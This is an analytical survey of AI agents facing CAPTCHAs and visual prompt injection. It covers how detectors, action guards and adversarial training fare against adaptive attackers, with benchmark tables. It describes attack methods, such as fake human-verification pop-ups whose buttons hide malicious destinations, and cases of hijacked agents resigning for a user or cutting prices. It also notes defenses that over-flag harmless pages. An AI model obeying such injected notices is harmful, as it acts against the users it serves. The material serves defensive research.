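A more recent candidate, described in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), brings back distorted lettering with a typeface that puts two letters in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading spells another of the same length, such as "HAPPY HUMAN".

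Ten people examined 300 such images between them and read both phrases correctly in 96.0%. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlines well, but none got the shaded phrase right in more than 1% of the images. A prompt that described both layers and how to read them hardly helped. Some models then offered a second phrase much more often, but it usually had nothing to do with the shading.

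This gap is wider than the one in Open CaptchaWorld, and it exists with models from 2026. A website could ask visitors to type the shaded phrase and treat an answer matching the outlines as a sign of a machine.

The gap disappeared, however, when İncidelen and colleagues tested copies an eighth as wide and as high. The models read the shaded phrase correctly in 94% to 100% of these smaller images, about as often as people did. If the software averages each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one, a black outline one pixel wide that crosses the block contributes only an eighth of the result, while shading that fills the block keeps its full strength.

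The models could therefore read the shading, and failed only when the image also contained sharper letters. An agent that looked at the picture at more than one size would probably read both phrases. Many applications already shrink screenshots for other reasons, so some agents might pass without being designed to. The test may still catch agents that nobody has prepared for it, but it is a poor basis for a CAPTCHA that attackers have time to study.

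### Visitors that a website may want

CAPTCHA designers assumed that automated visitors were malicious, but an agent may be buying something for a customer. Luo and colleagues treat CAPTCHAs as a flaw in the agent's environment and argue that agents must learn to solve them before people can rely on them for real tasks. The owner of a ticket site would object that an agent that can solve CAPTCHAs for a customer could also solve them for a scalper.

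Anon, a software vendor, argues that CAPTCHAs now keep out the wrong programs. Abusive bots pass the puzzle to a solving service, and in 2010 the cheapest services charged a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Agents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't use such services, so a customer's agent stops at the puzzle. Anon may overstate how reliably agents stop, since they can solve many puzzles themselves. But if an agent's developer tells it to respect bot checks, it will stop even at a puzzle it could solve.

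In 2026, Schneier received an email whose sender claimed to be such an agent. In the part quoted in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), the sender says it had read some sign-up forms but had not applied, because it would have had to pretend the questions were meant for it, which is what they were there to catch. A reader summarized the sender's proposal as a way to admit well-behaved agents that identify themselves.

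The simplest solution is for the agent to hand the puzzle to its user. The agent stays honest, but the user has to return to a task that was supposed to run unattended. This also weakens the CAPTCHA as evidence that the visitor is human, since a person solves the puzzle and a program does everything afterward.

Some companies instead let agents use their services without looking at a web page. Fortune lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among those that have launched command-line tools for agents. About a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents, and over half worry about agents getting access without permission.

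Browser Use, whose software ran the agents in Luo and colleagues' tests, has built a reverse CAPTCHA that tests whether a visitor is a model. daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes a sign-up page that gives visitors a math problem buried in random symbols and capital letters. A model can read the problem at once, but doing so would be impractical for a person. However, a person can paste it into a chatbot, just as a bot can send a CAPTCHA image to a paid worker, so the answer shows that a model took part but not who is using it or why.

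It is more useful for a shop to know whether a customer authorized the agent to make a particular purchase, and no puzzle can verify that. A cryptographic signature could identify the company that runs the agent, but the signature would be the same if a pop-up had hijacked the agent. Teaching agents to get past bot checks could increase the risk of hijacking, because an agent that does whatever a verification box requires may also obey a fake one.

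## From 2025: Detectors and guards tested by adaptive attackers

A fake verification box may contain only a heading, a sentence and a button, just like a real one. Developers have tried several ways to keep agents from acting on such fakes. A detector checks the screen and raises an alarm if it finds an attack. An action guard compares the agent's next action with what the user asked for. The simplest method is to put a warning, or a few worked examples, in the agent's prompt.

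The developers of these defenses mostly report good results, and some report perfect ones. But in AdaptiveVPI, a test published in November 2026, ordinary-looking notices got past most of the defenses. The attacks succeeded even more often when the attacker revised the notices in response to the defense.

### Measuring how plain a page is

SnapGuard, the detector built by Du and colleagues, makes two checks on a screenshot without using a large model. The first measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. If g is the size of that change, SnapGuard calculates its variance,

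φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

A busy page has flat areas, soft shading and hard edges, so φ is high. Suppose four pixels have changes of 0, 50, 100 and 250. The average is 100 and the average square is 18,750. Subtracting the square of the average, 10,000, gives a φ of 8,750. If a plain panel covers most of the picture and the changes become 0, 0, 20 and 60, φ drops to 600. SnapGuard flags any screenshot with φ below 4,450, a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless images.

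For the second check, SnapGuard runs a text-recognition program and searches the recovered words for phrases that request a click or a password, invite the reader to follow a link, or tell the reader to override earlier instructions.

In its developers' tests on eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard caught 66% on average, flagged 9% of harmless images and took 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when asked directly whether an image contained an attack, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard caught over 80% of VPI-Bench attacks, but only 13% of screenshots in which the attacker had altered a product photograph. Its false alarm rate was 4% on single pictures and 14% on screenshots, the kind of image an agent receives.

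Both checks detect traits that attacks tend to share rather than harm itself, and many honest pages are also plain and ask for a click.

### A small model that works beside the agent

A guard can also be a vision-language model trained to detect attacks. This can help even if the agent's own model can recognize them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BrowseSafe++* that some models flagged injected instructions when asked to look for them, yet followed the same instructions while carrying out a task.

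WARD is a guard of this kind. It receives the user's task, the page's text and the screenshot, and reports whether the page contains an attack, where the attack is and what it is meant to do. Cao, Chen and colleagues (*WARD*, 2026) trained it on 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless. Many of the harmless pages also had an added notice, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat every pop-up as an attack.

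The guard reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can also include text meant to mislead the guard. In the next stage of training, the researchers therefore added text designed to make the guard classify a malicious page as harmless. The smaller version of WARD caught only 62% of attacks with such text in the page's code before this stage, and all of them afterward.

The last stage resembled adversarial training for image classifiers. A second model repeatedly revised attacks using the guard's responses, and the researchers trained the guard on the attacks that got past it. With ten attempts per attack, the second model beat the smaller guard in 28.8% of cases before this stage and 5.6% afterward.

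On VPI-Bench, WARD reduced attack success from 33.7% to zero for a computer-use agent and from 77.0% to zero for a browser-use agent. During ordinary web tasks, it flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of steps. It took less time than the agents needed to choose an action, so it didn't slow them down.

These figures are excellent, but the main adaptive test used the same attack program used to train the guard, though on websites new to it. Only about 3% of attacks succeeded in a test with a different attacker, but that test involved just text. The researchers say that WARD may not work against pixel changes too small to see.

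### Comparing the action with the task

DeAction checks what the agent is about to do. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count an action as acceptable if it serves the user's request and not someone else's, causes no unauthorized harm, and could reasonably help finish the task, even if it isn't the best next step.

DeAction uses a quick check to approve obvious actions, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. For anything else, a model checks the screen for suspicious instructions, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the result and compares it with the task. If DeAction rejects the action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it propose another. This approach has an advantage over screen detectors because a notice that looks ordinary can still lead to an action that doesn't fit the task, such as posting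 a private file on a forum when the user is shopping for a television.

On high-risk cases from RedTeamCUA, DeAction reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. Claude also completed 76% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 44% without DeAction. Across all tests, agents recovered from 78% of the actions DeAction flagged.

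The checks took about a quarter of each step, or 7.2 of 28.1 seconds. Ning and colleagues also found that well-disguised instructions could get past both the quick check and the search for suspicious text. In other cases the guard was wrong about what a click at given coordinates would do.

### Warnings and worked examples

Adding a warning to the prompt is easy but seems to do little. In the WARD paper's comparison on VPI-Bench, a warning lowered the average success rate of attacks on a computer-use agent only from 33.7% to 33.0%, and the rate rose on the Amazon pages.

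Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, got much better results by giving the agent examples to follow. Each example pairs a screenshot with a good response, in which the agent lists anything risky or distracting on the screen before choosing an action. Some examples show harmless screens so that the agent doesn't become suspicious of everything. The examples reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%, a 91.2% reduction, while an instruction to ignore pop-ups reduced it by only 7.6%. Fewer than three examples were enough for each kind of attack.

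The defense worked best when the agent considered the risks before planning its next action. This fits the earlier finding that agents often explain their plans in words taken from the pop-up, since an agent that has already adopted such a plan has less reason to question it.

### When the attacker can revise

Apart from WARD's, these results come from attacks that did not adapt to the defense. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors and found that they relied heavily on explicit commands. The best text detectors caught over 90% of some sets of attacks that contained a command, but almost none of the attacks that lacked one. The researchers then rewrote one set by hand to remove the commands while keeping the purpose. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains malicious instructions, caught 70% of the originals and 36% of the rewritten versions.

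More training data from the same source wouldn't necessarily have helped. Liu and colleagues trained one detector on a single kind of attack, and it caught 90% of new examples of that kind but none of any other kind.

The most thorough adaptive tests so far concern text. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers chose an attack for each defense that repeatedly revised its text based on the results. Most of the defenses were originally reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

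| Kind of text defense | Examples tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasize the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate detector trained to avoid false alarms | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparison of two runs of the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

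More than 500 people also competed to beat the defenses. They collectively succeeded on every case in a selected group, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

Nasr and colleagues observe that many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful. They presented the attacker's step as routine procedure, so a detector couldn't have flagged them without also flagging a lot of ordinary business writing. The researchers still think detectors are useful against careless attackers.

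Attacks collected from real websites show the same pattern. The attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on only a few percent of tasks against some agents when Chen and colleagues replayed them unchanged. After repeated revision, attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across the agents tested.

### Ordinary notices with hidden destinations

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, which extends this kind of test to agents that look at screens. It uses pictures of ten websites, each with one ordinary task. On the Walmart page, for example, the user wants a 55-inch television at the lowest price.

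A pop-up covers part of each page and asks the visitor to prove they are human, sign in, allow notifications or add a browser extension. It has six versions, two of them fake human-verification checks, and none mentions anything harmful. Its button downloads a file, opens a fake sign-in page or opens a page that requests access permissions. The button's destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot. Combining ten sites, six pop-ups and three destinations gives 180 pages for each of the two kinds of agent, or 360 in total.

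Zhang and colleagues recorded three outcomes:

- Diversion means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicked, typed or did something similar there.
- Compromise means that it requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission before any alarm.

A download involves no second page, so only the last outcome applies to it. As in earlier tests, some attacks failed even without a defense. The unprotected browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run but did nothing there in 15.3% of them.

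The attacker knew how each defense worked but had no access to its internals. For each page, a model had up to ten tries to revise the notice using feedback from the defense. It wasn't allowed to change the user's task or the button's destination. The next table gives compromise rates before and after revision.

| Defense | Computer use, original | Computer use, revised | Browser use, original | Browser use, revised |
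|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 96.5% | 99.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| Worked examples | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Averaged over all the defenses, revised notices compromised both kinds of agent about 92% of the time.

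The attacker hardly needed to revise its notices to get past WARD. The same researchers confirmed that WARD stopped all the explicit pop-ups from VPI-Bench, including download pages that compromised an unprotected agent 82.7% of the time. But it made almost no difference against AdaptiveVPI's original notices, because they didn't state a malicious purpose, which is what WARD had learned to recognize.

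SnapGuard did much better at first, but nearly all its alarms came from its check for plainness, so it was reacting to how the pages looked, which the attacker controls. Of the computer-use runs with a second page, 76.7% reached that page on the original pages, and none went further, because SnapGuard raised an alarm there. On the revised pages, 90.8% reached the second page and 83.3% interacted with it.

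DeAction and the worked examples were most effective when the request was unrelated to the task. When the task was to find a television, DeAction rejected clicks on the notices about notifications and browser extensions, and the examples led the computer-use agent to dismiss the same notices. Requests to sign in or pass a human-verification check are harder to reject because they may well be necessary steps.

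That helps explain why the fake human-verification notices were the most successful group of original notices against computer-use agents. They compromised the agent in 91.1% of runs, averaged across all defenses, and in every run when the button led straight to a download.

### How far the results carry over

The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Larger commercial agents might refuse more often.

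The researchers also tested detectors and guards on replayed runs. They recorded what an unprotected agent did, applied the defense to the recording and ended the run at the first alarm. This is a reasonable test for a detector that stops the agent. For DeAction, however, it leaves out the correction step, in which the agent can recover and complete the user's task, so replay could make DeAction look less useful than it is. Replay could also make DeAction look more secure than it is, because it leaves out any later attempt by the agent to follow the attack after a rejection.

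Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction's guard with a weaker model than its developers had. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, while Ning and colleagues had used GPT-5.1. The weaker model probably explains some of the gap between the two sets of results.

The attacks did carry over to other small models. The researchers tested pages that had worked on Qwen, unchanged, on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Average compromise rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, depending on the model and the kind of agent. Readable text again transferred more easily than altered pixels had.

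### What the pixels leave out

If an honest shop and an attacker display exactly the same sign-in notice, a detector that receives only the screenshot must give both pages the same score. For this notice, the share of attacks it catches equals its false alarm rate. A sharper image or a larger model changes the score but can't separate the two pages, because the difference between them isn't in the screenshot.

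A recent training method makes the limit easy to see. Chen and colleagues trained small detectors on pairs of pages that were identical except that one, x⁺, contained an attack and the other, x⁻, didn't. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training minimized

log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

This penalty approaches zero once the attacked page scores well over m points higher than its twin. Training on pairs keeps the detector from relying on the page's topic or layout, since both pages share those. The method works well when the attack is visible. The screenshot detector flagged 6.1% of harmless pages, and its published accuracy implies it caught about 93% of attacks. But if the two pages look identical, then f(x⁺) = f(x⁻), and the penalty stays at log(1 + exp(m)) however long training lasts.

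The browser needs a link's destination to follow it, so the application could pass that address to a guard. WARD takes only the text and element names from the page's code, which probably leaves out link addresses. Even with the address, a guard couldn't always tell whether a link is safe, since many honest websites send visitors to another company's page to sign in.

### Retraining the detector

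Zhang and colleagues also trained WARD on their attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to 0% for both kinds of agent. To measure false alarms, they replaced the notices with legitimate ones and removed the malicious destinations.

| | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, computer use | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, browser use | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, computer use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
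| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, browser use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups, computer use | 0% | 45.6% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups, browser use | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned largely that pop-ups are dangerous. The harmless notices were worded differently from the malicious ones, which helped it tell them apart. If honest websites had used the same wording as the malicious notices, its false alarm rate would presumably have been close to 100%. The 0% was also measured on the original notices it had trained on, and an attacker who revised them might have done better.

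DeAction had a similar problem without retraining. On ordinary pages, half of them with a cookie banner, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs. Some of its protection for browser-use agents therefore came from stopping them even on harmless pages.

### How rare attacks multiply false alarms

A false alarm rate of 38.9% is worse in practice than it sounds, because most pop-ups are harmless. Suppose one pop-up in 1,000 is malicious. The retrained detector catches it, and also flags 38.9% of the other 999, or about 389. In general, if a share b of pages is malicious and a detector catches a share d of attacks and flags a share f of harmless pages, then

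false alarms per attack caught = f × (1 − b) / (d × b)

The table applies this to several defenses, assuming one attack per 1,000 pages or actions. Some detection and false alarm rates are calculated from other published figures.

| Defense and test | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained WARD, browser-use pop-ups | 76.7% | 100% | 766 |
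| Retrained WARD, computer-use pop-ups | 38.9% | 100% | 389 |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked to find attacks in page code | 14.3% | 97% | 148 |
| DeAction's best version, labeled actions | 6.8% | 77% | 89 |
| Chen and colleagues' screenshot detector | 6.1% | 93% | 65 |
| Original WARD, its developers' tests | 0.25% | 100% | 2.5 |

The tests differ too much to rank the defenses. The last row, for example, combines false alarms during ordinary web tasks with results on attacks whose purpose was mostly explicit. The same detector had a low false alarm rate but missed nearly all of AdaptiveVPI's notices.

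Published accuracy figures often hide this problem because test sets contain so many attacks. In the test set used for DeAction's row, 1,000 of 2,264 actions were bad, and about 90% of alarms were correct. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, about 1% of alarms would be correct.

Nobody knows the true share of malicious pop-ups, and one in 1,000 may be too high. Chen and colleagues started with 1.09 million pages that a real browser agent had visited and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. They judged that 5.3% of these flagged pages contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. The share among all the pages the agent visited was presumably much lower.

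False alarms also add up across a page if a detector checks each comment or message separately. Liu and colleagues combined several text detectors and found a false alarm rate of 2.48% per piece of text. Their forum and project pages had 6.7 pieces on average, so a harmless page has about a 15.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the task, an agent with the retrained detector would abandon more than a third of the tasks that involve a harmless pop-up. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) instead describes letting a flagged action go ahead if the user authorizes it. But a user who has correctly approved 389 harmless pop-ups is likely to approve the malicious one too, particularly since it looks the same.

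## From 2025: Training agents to ignore injected commands

An agent that ignores a malicious notice can carry on with its task without interrupting anyone. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have been training their agents to do this by attacking the agents and rewarding them for resisting. The results are much better than detectors' record might suggest. In one browser test, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5.

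### An attacker that rehearses

The method is adversarial training, as with image classifiers, except that a language model writes the attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for Atlas, a browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections, for example in an email that the agent will open. The attacker model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises and retests the draft, often several times, before committing to a final version.

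The record is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it shows what to change in a failed attack, whether the attack almost worked or the agent ignored it completely. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders its agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over real attackers.

Earlier automated attackers mostly got a model to output a specific phrase or take a single wrong step. OpenAI's attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

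OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks, concentrating on the ones that still worked, and gave the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also used the successful attacks to find where to improve the monitoring and the standing instructions around the model. The cycle then repeats with new attacks.

Anthropic uses a similar combination for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Training exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look urgent or official. Classifiers scan all untrusted content, including images, and human security researchers keep testing the agent with attacks. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic considered human researchers consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

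### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI's next attacker, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026), was a model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training. In prepared scenarios that weren't part of its training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human attackers did so in 13%. After practicing on a simulation, it also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

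GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models. It received a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders received one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything, much as the retrained WARD detector had come to flag pop-ups in general. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability in these models, and attributes their gains to better resistance rather than more refusals.

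In the best-known result, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. On indirect injections, the kind an agent faces when it reads a stranger's web page, its failure rate was about 75 times as high, at 3.77% according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

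OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them.

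However, the 99.79% measures resistance to the kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, yet the finished GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. A low failure rate therefore depends partly on how good the attacker is. Image classifiers had the same problem in 2018, when a network trained against a weak attack did badly against a stronger one.

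### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 separates the model's own resistance from the effect of outside safeguards. It includes a computer-use test and a browser test.

The computer-use test has 14 scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each and can optimize its attacks on those same scenarios. The safeguards are probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

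The browser test has 129 scenarios that Anthropic kept out of training, with ten attempts at each. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. The safeguards here are Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

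The table gives results for models that reason before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from an earlier test and appear in Vachhani's *When Guardrails Fail* (2026).

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
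| Computer use, earlier test | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 200 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
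| Browser use, July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use, July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attack success rates are comparable only within a test. The browser and computer-use tests used different attackers, scenarios and goals, so Opus 4.8's fourfold higher rate in the browser test doesn't mean the model is four times as easy to attack there.

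Training accounts for most of the resistance of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser, since few attacks worked on them even without safeguards. For Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, auto mode brought the number of broken scenarios close to zero. The probes alone did much less in the computer-use test, where Shade broke eight of Opus 4.8's scenarios with them and seven without. That difference is almost certainly chance, but the result gives no evidence that the probes fully protected any scenario.

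Safeguards had also accounted for most of the improvement in Anthropic's results for the first browser agents. Against an attacker that combined known techniques, Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5 both failed 13.8% of the time without safeguards. Improved safeguards reduced this to 2.0% and 1.9% respectively, and lowered Opus 4.5's failure rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

Resistance in one kind of task also doesn't always carry over to another. Mythos 5 ranked second in the computer-use test but far behind Sonnet 5 in the browser test. Reasoning before acting doesn't reliably protect models either. It raised the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered the rate for attacks on coding tasks from 17.44% to 7.03%.

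### Why 200 attempts didn't break everything

As with clicks on pop-ups, *k* independent attempts with success rate *p* succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Opus 4.6, *p* was 0.178 and *k* was 200. The chance that all 200 attempts fail is about one in 10¹⁷, so the attacker should have broken every scenario, but it broke 78.6% of them.

That percentage equals 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% with safeguards equals 8 out of 14, so the earlier test probably also had 14 scenarios, of which three withstood all 200 attempts. The formula fails because 17.8% is an average over scenarios that differ widely. The next table shows three ways to get that average and the expected share of scenarios broken in each.

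| Attempts per scenario | All 14 scenarios at 17.8% | 11 scenarios at 22.7%, 3 at zero | 3 scenarios at 75%, 8 at 3%, 3 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 72.6% | 36.4% |
| 200 | 100% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

All three cases look identical after one attempt. The two uneven cases are far apart after ten attempts, but both end up close to the observed 78.6%. The average alone therefore can't show how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate. When scenarios differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average always overestimates how many will break.

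The browser results show the same pattern with many more scenarios. The last column below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only scenarios where at least one did. It can't be lower than 10%, because each of those scenarios had at least one success in ten attempts.

| Model, without safeguards | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios broken | Success per attempt where the scenario broke |
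|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 126 | 81 | 50% |
| Mythos 5 | 125 | 71 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 41 | 11 | 43% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 9 | 13% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly because attacks stopped working in most scenarios. Where they still worked, they succeeded 43% of the time, not much less than before. In the computer-use test, all of Opus 5's roughly 15 failures in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. Sonnet 5's few browser failures were more scattered, and the formula predicts them fairly closely.

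Uneven difficulty helps a user who runs into a random attack, since the average success rate overstates what repeated attempts can achieve. It helps much less against an attacker who can choose the scenario, because anyone who finds one of the 11 weak scenarios will keep using it, and the relevant rate is then closer to 43% than to 3.7%.

The zeros with auto mode also have a margin of error. If 2.3% of similar scenarios were breakable, a sample of 129 scenarios would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a smaller margin, but attempts on the same scenario aren't independent enough to justify it.

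### The Gray Swan test

Companies that test only their own models can choose scenarios that suit them. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, partly addresses this problem. People competed to attack leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing data or triggering unwanted payments. The version in the Opus 5 card uses 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

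An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic doesn't treat the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as comparable, because the people who created the attacks had targeted that model directly.

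OpenAI used a larger version of the test, with 1,810 attacks. GPT-6 Astra's rate after 15 attempts was 8.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27.0%. Sol's rate on the smaller version, which has the same name, was 20.0% after the same number of attempts. Ranking Opus 5's 2.0% against Astra's 8.5% would repeat the mistake of comparing different tests.

Sol and its two smaller relatives also show how much depends on who writes the attacks.

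| Model | Failures per attempt in OpenAI's indirect tests | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models rank in opposite order in the two columns. Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but was more than twice as vulnerable to attacks written by outsiders. One plausible explanation is that all three models learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, and the largest was best at applying what it learned to unfamiliar attacks. The differences in the first column are too small to conclude much from the order, but the second column leaves little doubt that a model can score well against the training attacker and still be seriously vulnerable to other attacks.

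Gray Swan's attacks are fixed, however, and fixed tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan test because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. An August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connected apps, but the result was almost uninformative because GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%. OpenAI has since retired that test as well.

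### Attacks in pictures and attacks on cheaper models

Most of these results provide little evidence about attacks through images. GPT-Red's training scenarios let it control things like a local file, a banner on a web page, an email or a tool's output. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) lists injections through images among GPT-Red's weaknesses. If the attacker is poor at using images, the defending models get little practice in resisting image attacks. Models have also not always applied rules learned from typed text to words in pictures.

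Anthropic's browser scenarios include attacks delivered through screenshots and attacks delivered as page text, but the published rates combine the two. Its computer-use test is better evidence about visual attacks because the model works through the graphical interface. In that test, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of the 14 scenarios, though with so few scenarios the true share could still be almost 30%.

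Notices like those in AdaptiveVPI, which compromised small open models about 92% of the time, are harder to train against. A simulator defines where each button leads, so training can penalize an agent for clicking a fake sign-in button even though nothing on the page looks wrong. But neither an agent nor a detector can distinguish that page by sight from a legitimate one with the same notice. At best, the agent can learn to check the address or ask the user whenever it sees such a notice.

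Many people also use models weaker than the most publicized ones. Companies often run a smaller model to save money, and Luna's 43.9% suggests that this can reduce security. Safeguards help smaller models too. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 12.0% of the time in Anthropic's early browser test and 2.4% with the improved safeguards, which was better than the much larger Opus 4.5 without them. Even users who pick the strongest model may not always get it, because some safety classifiers pass an Opus 5 conversation to Opus 4.8, which was far easier to hijack in the browser before safeguards.

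### Near zero and never solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Results since then are more encouraging than that statement suggests, but they don't contradict it, because agents can become much harder to hijack even if no one can guarantee that the next attack will fail. OpenAI also expected its training to make attacks more difficult and expensive, and the evidence from 2026 supports that.

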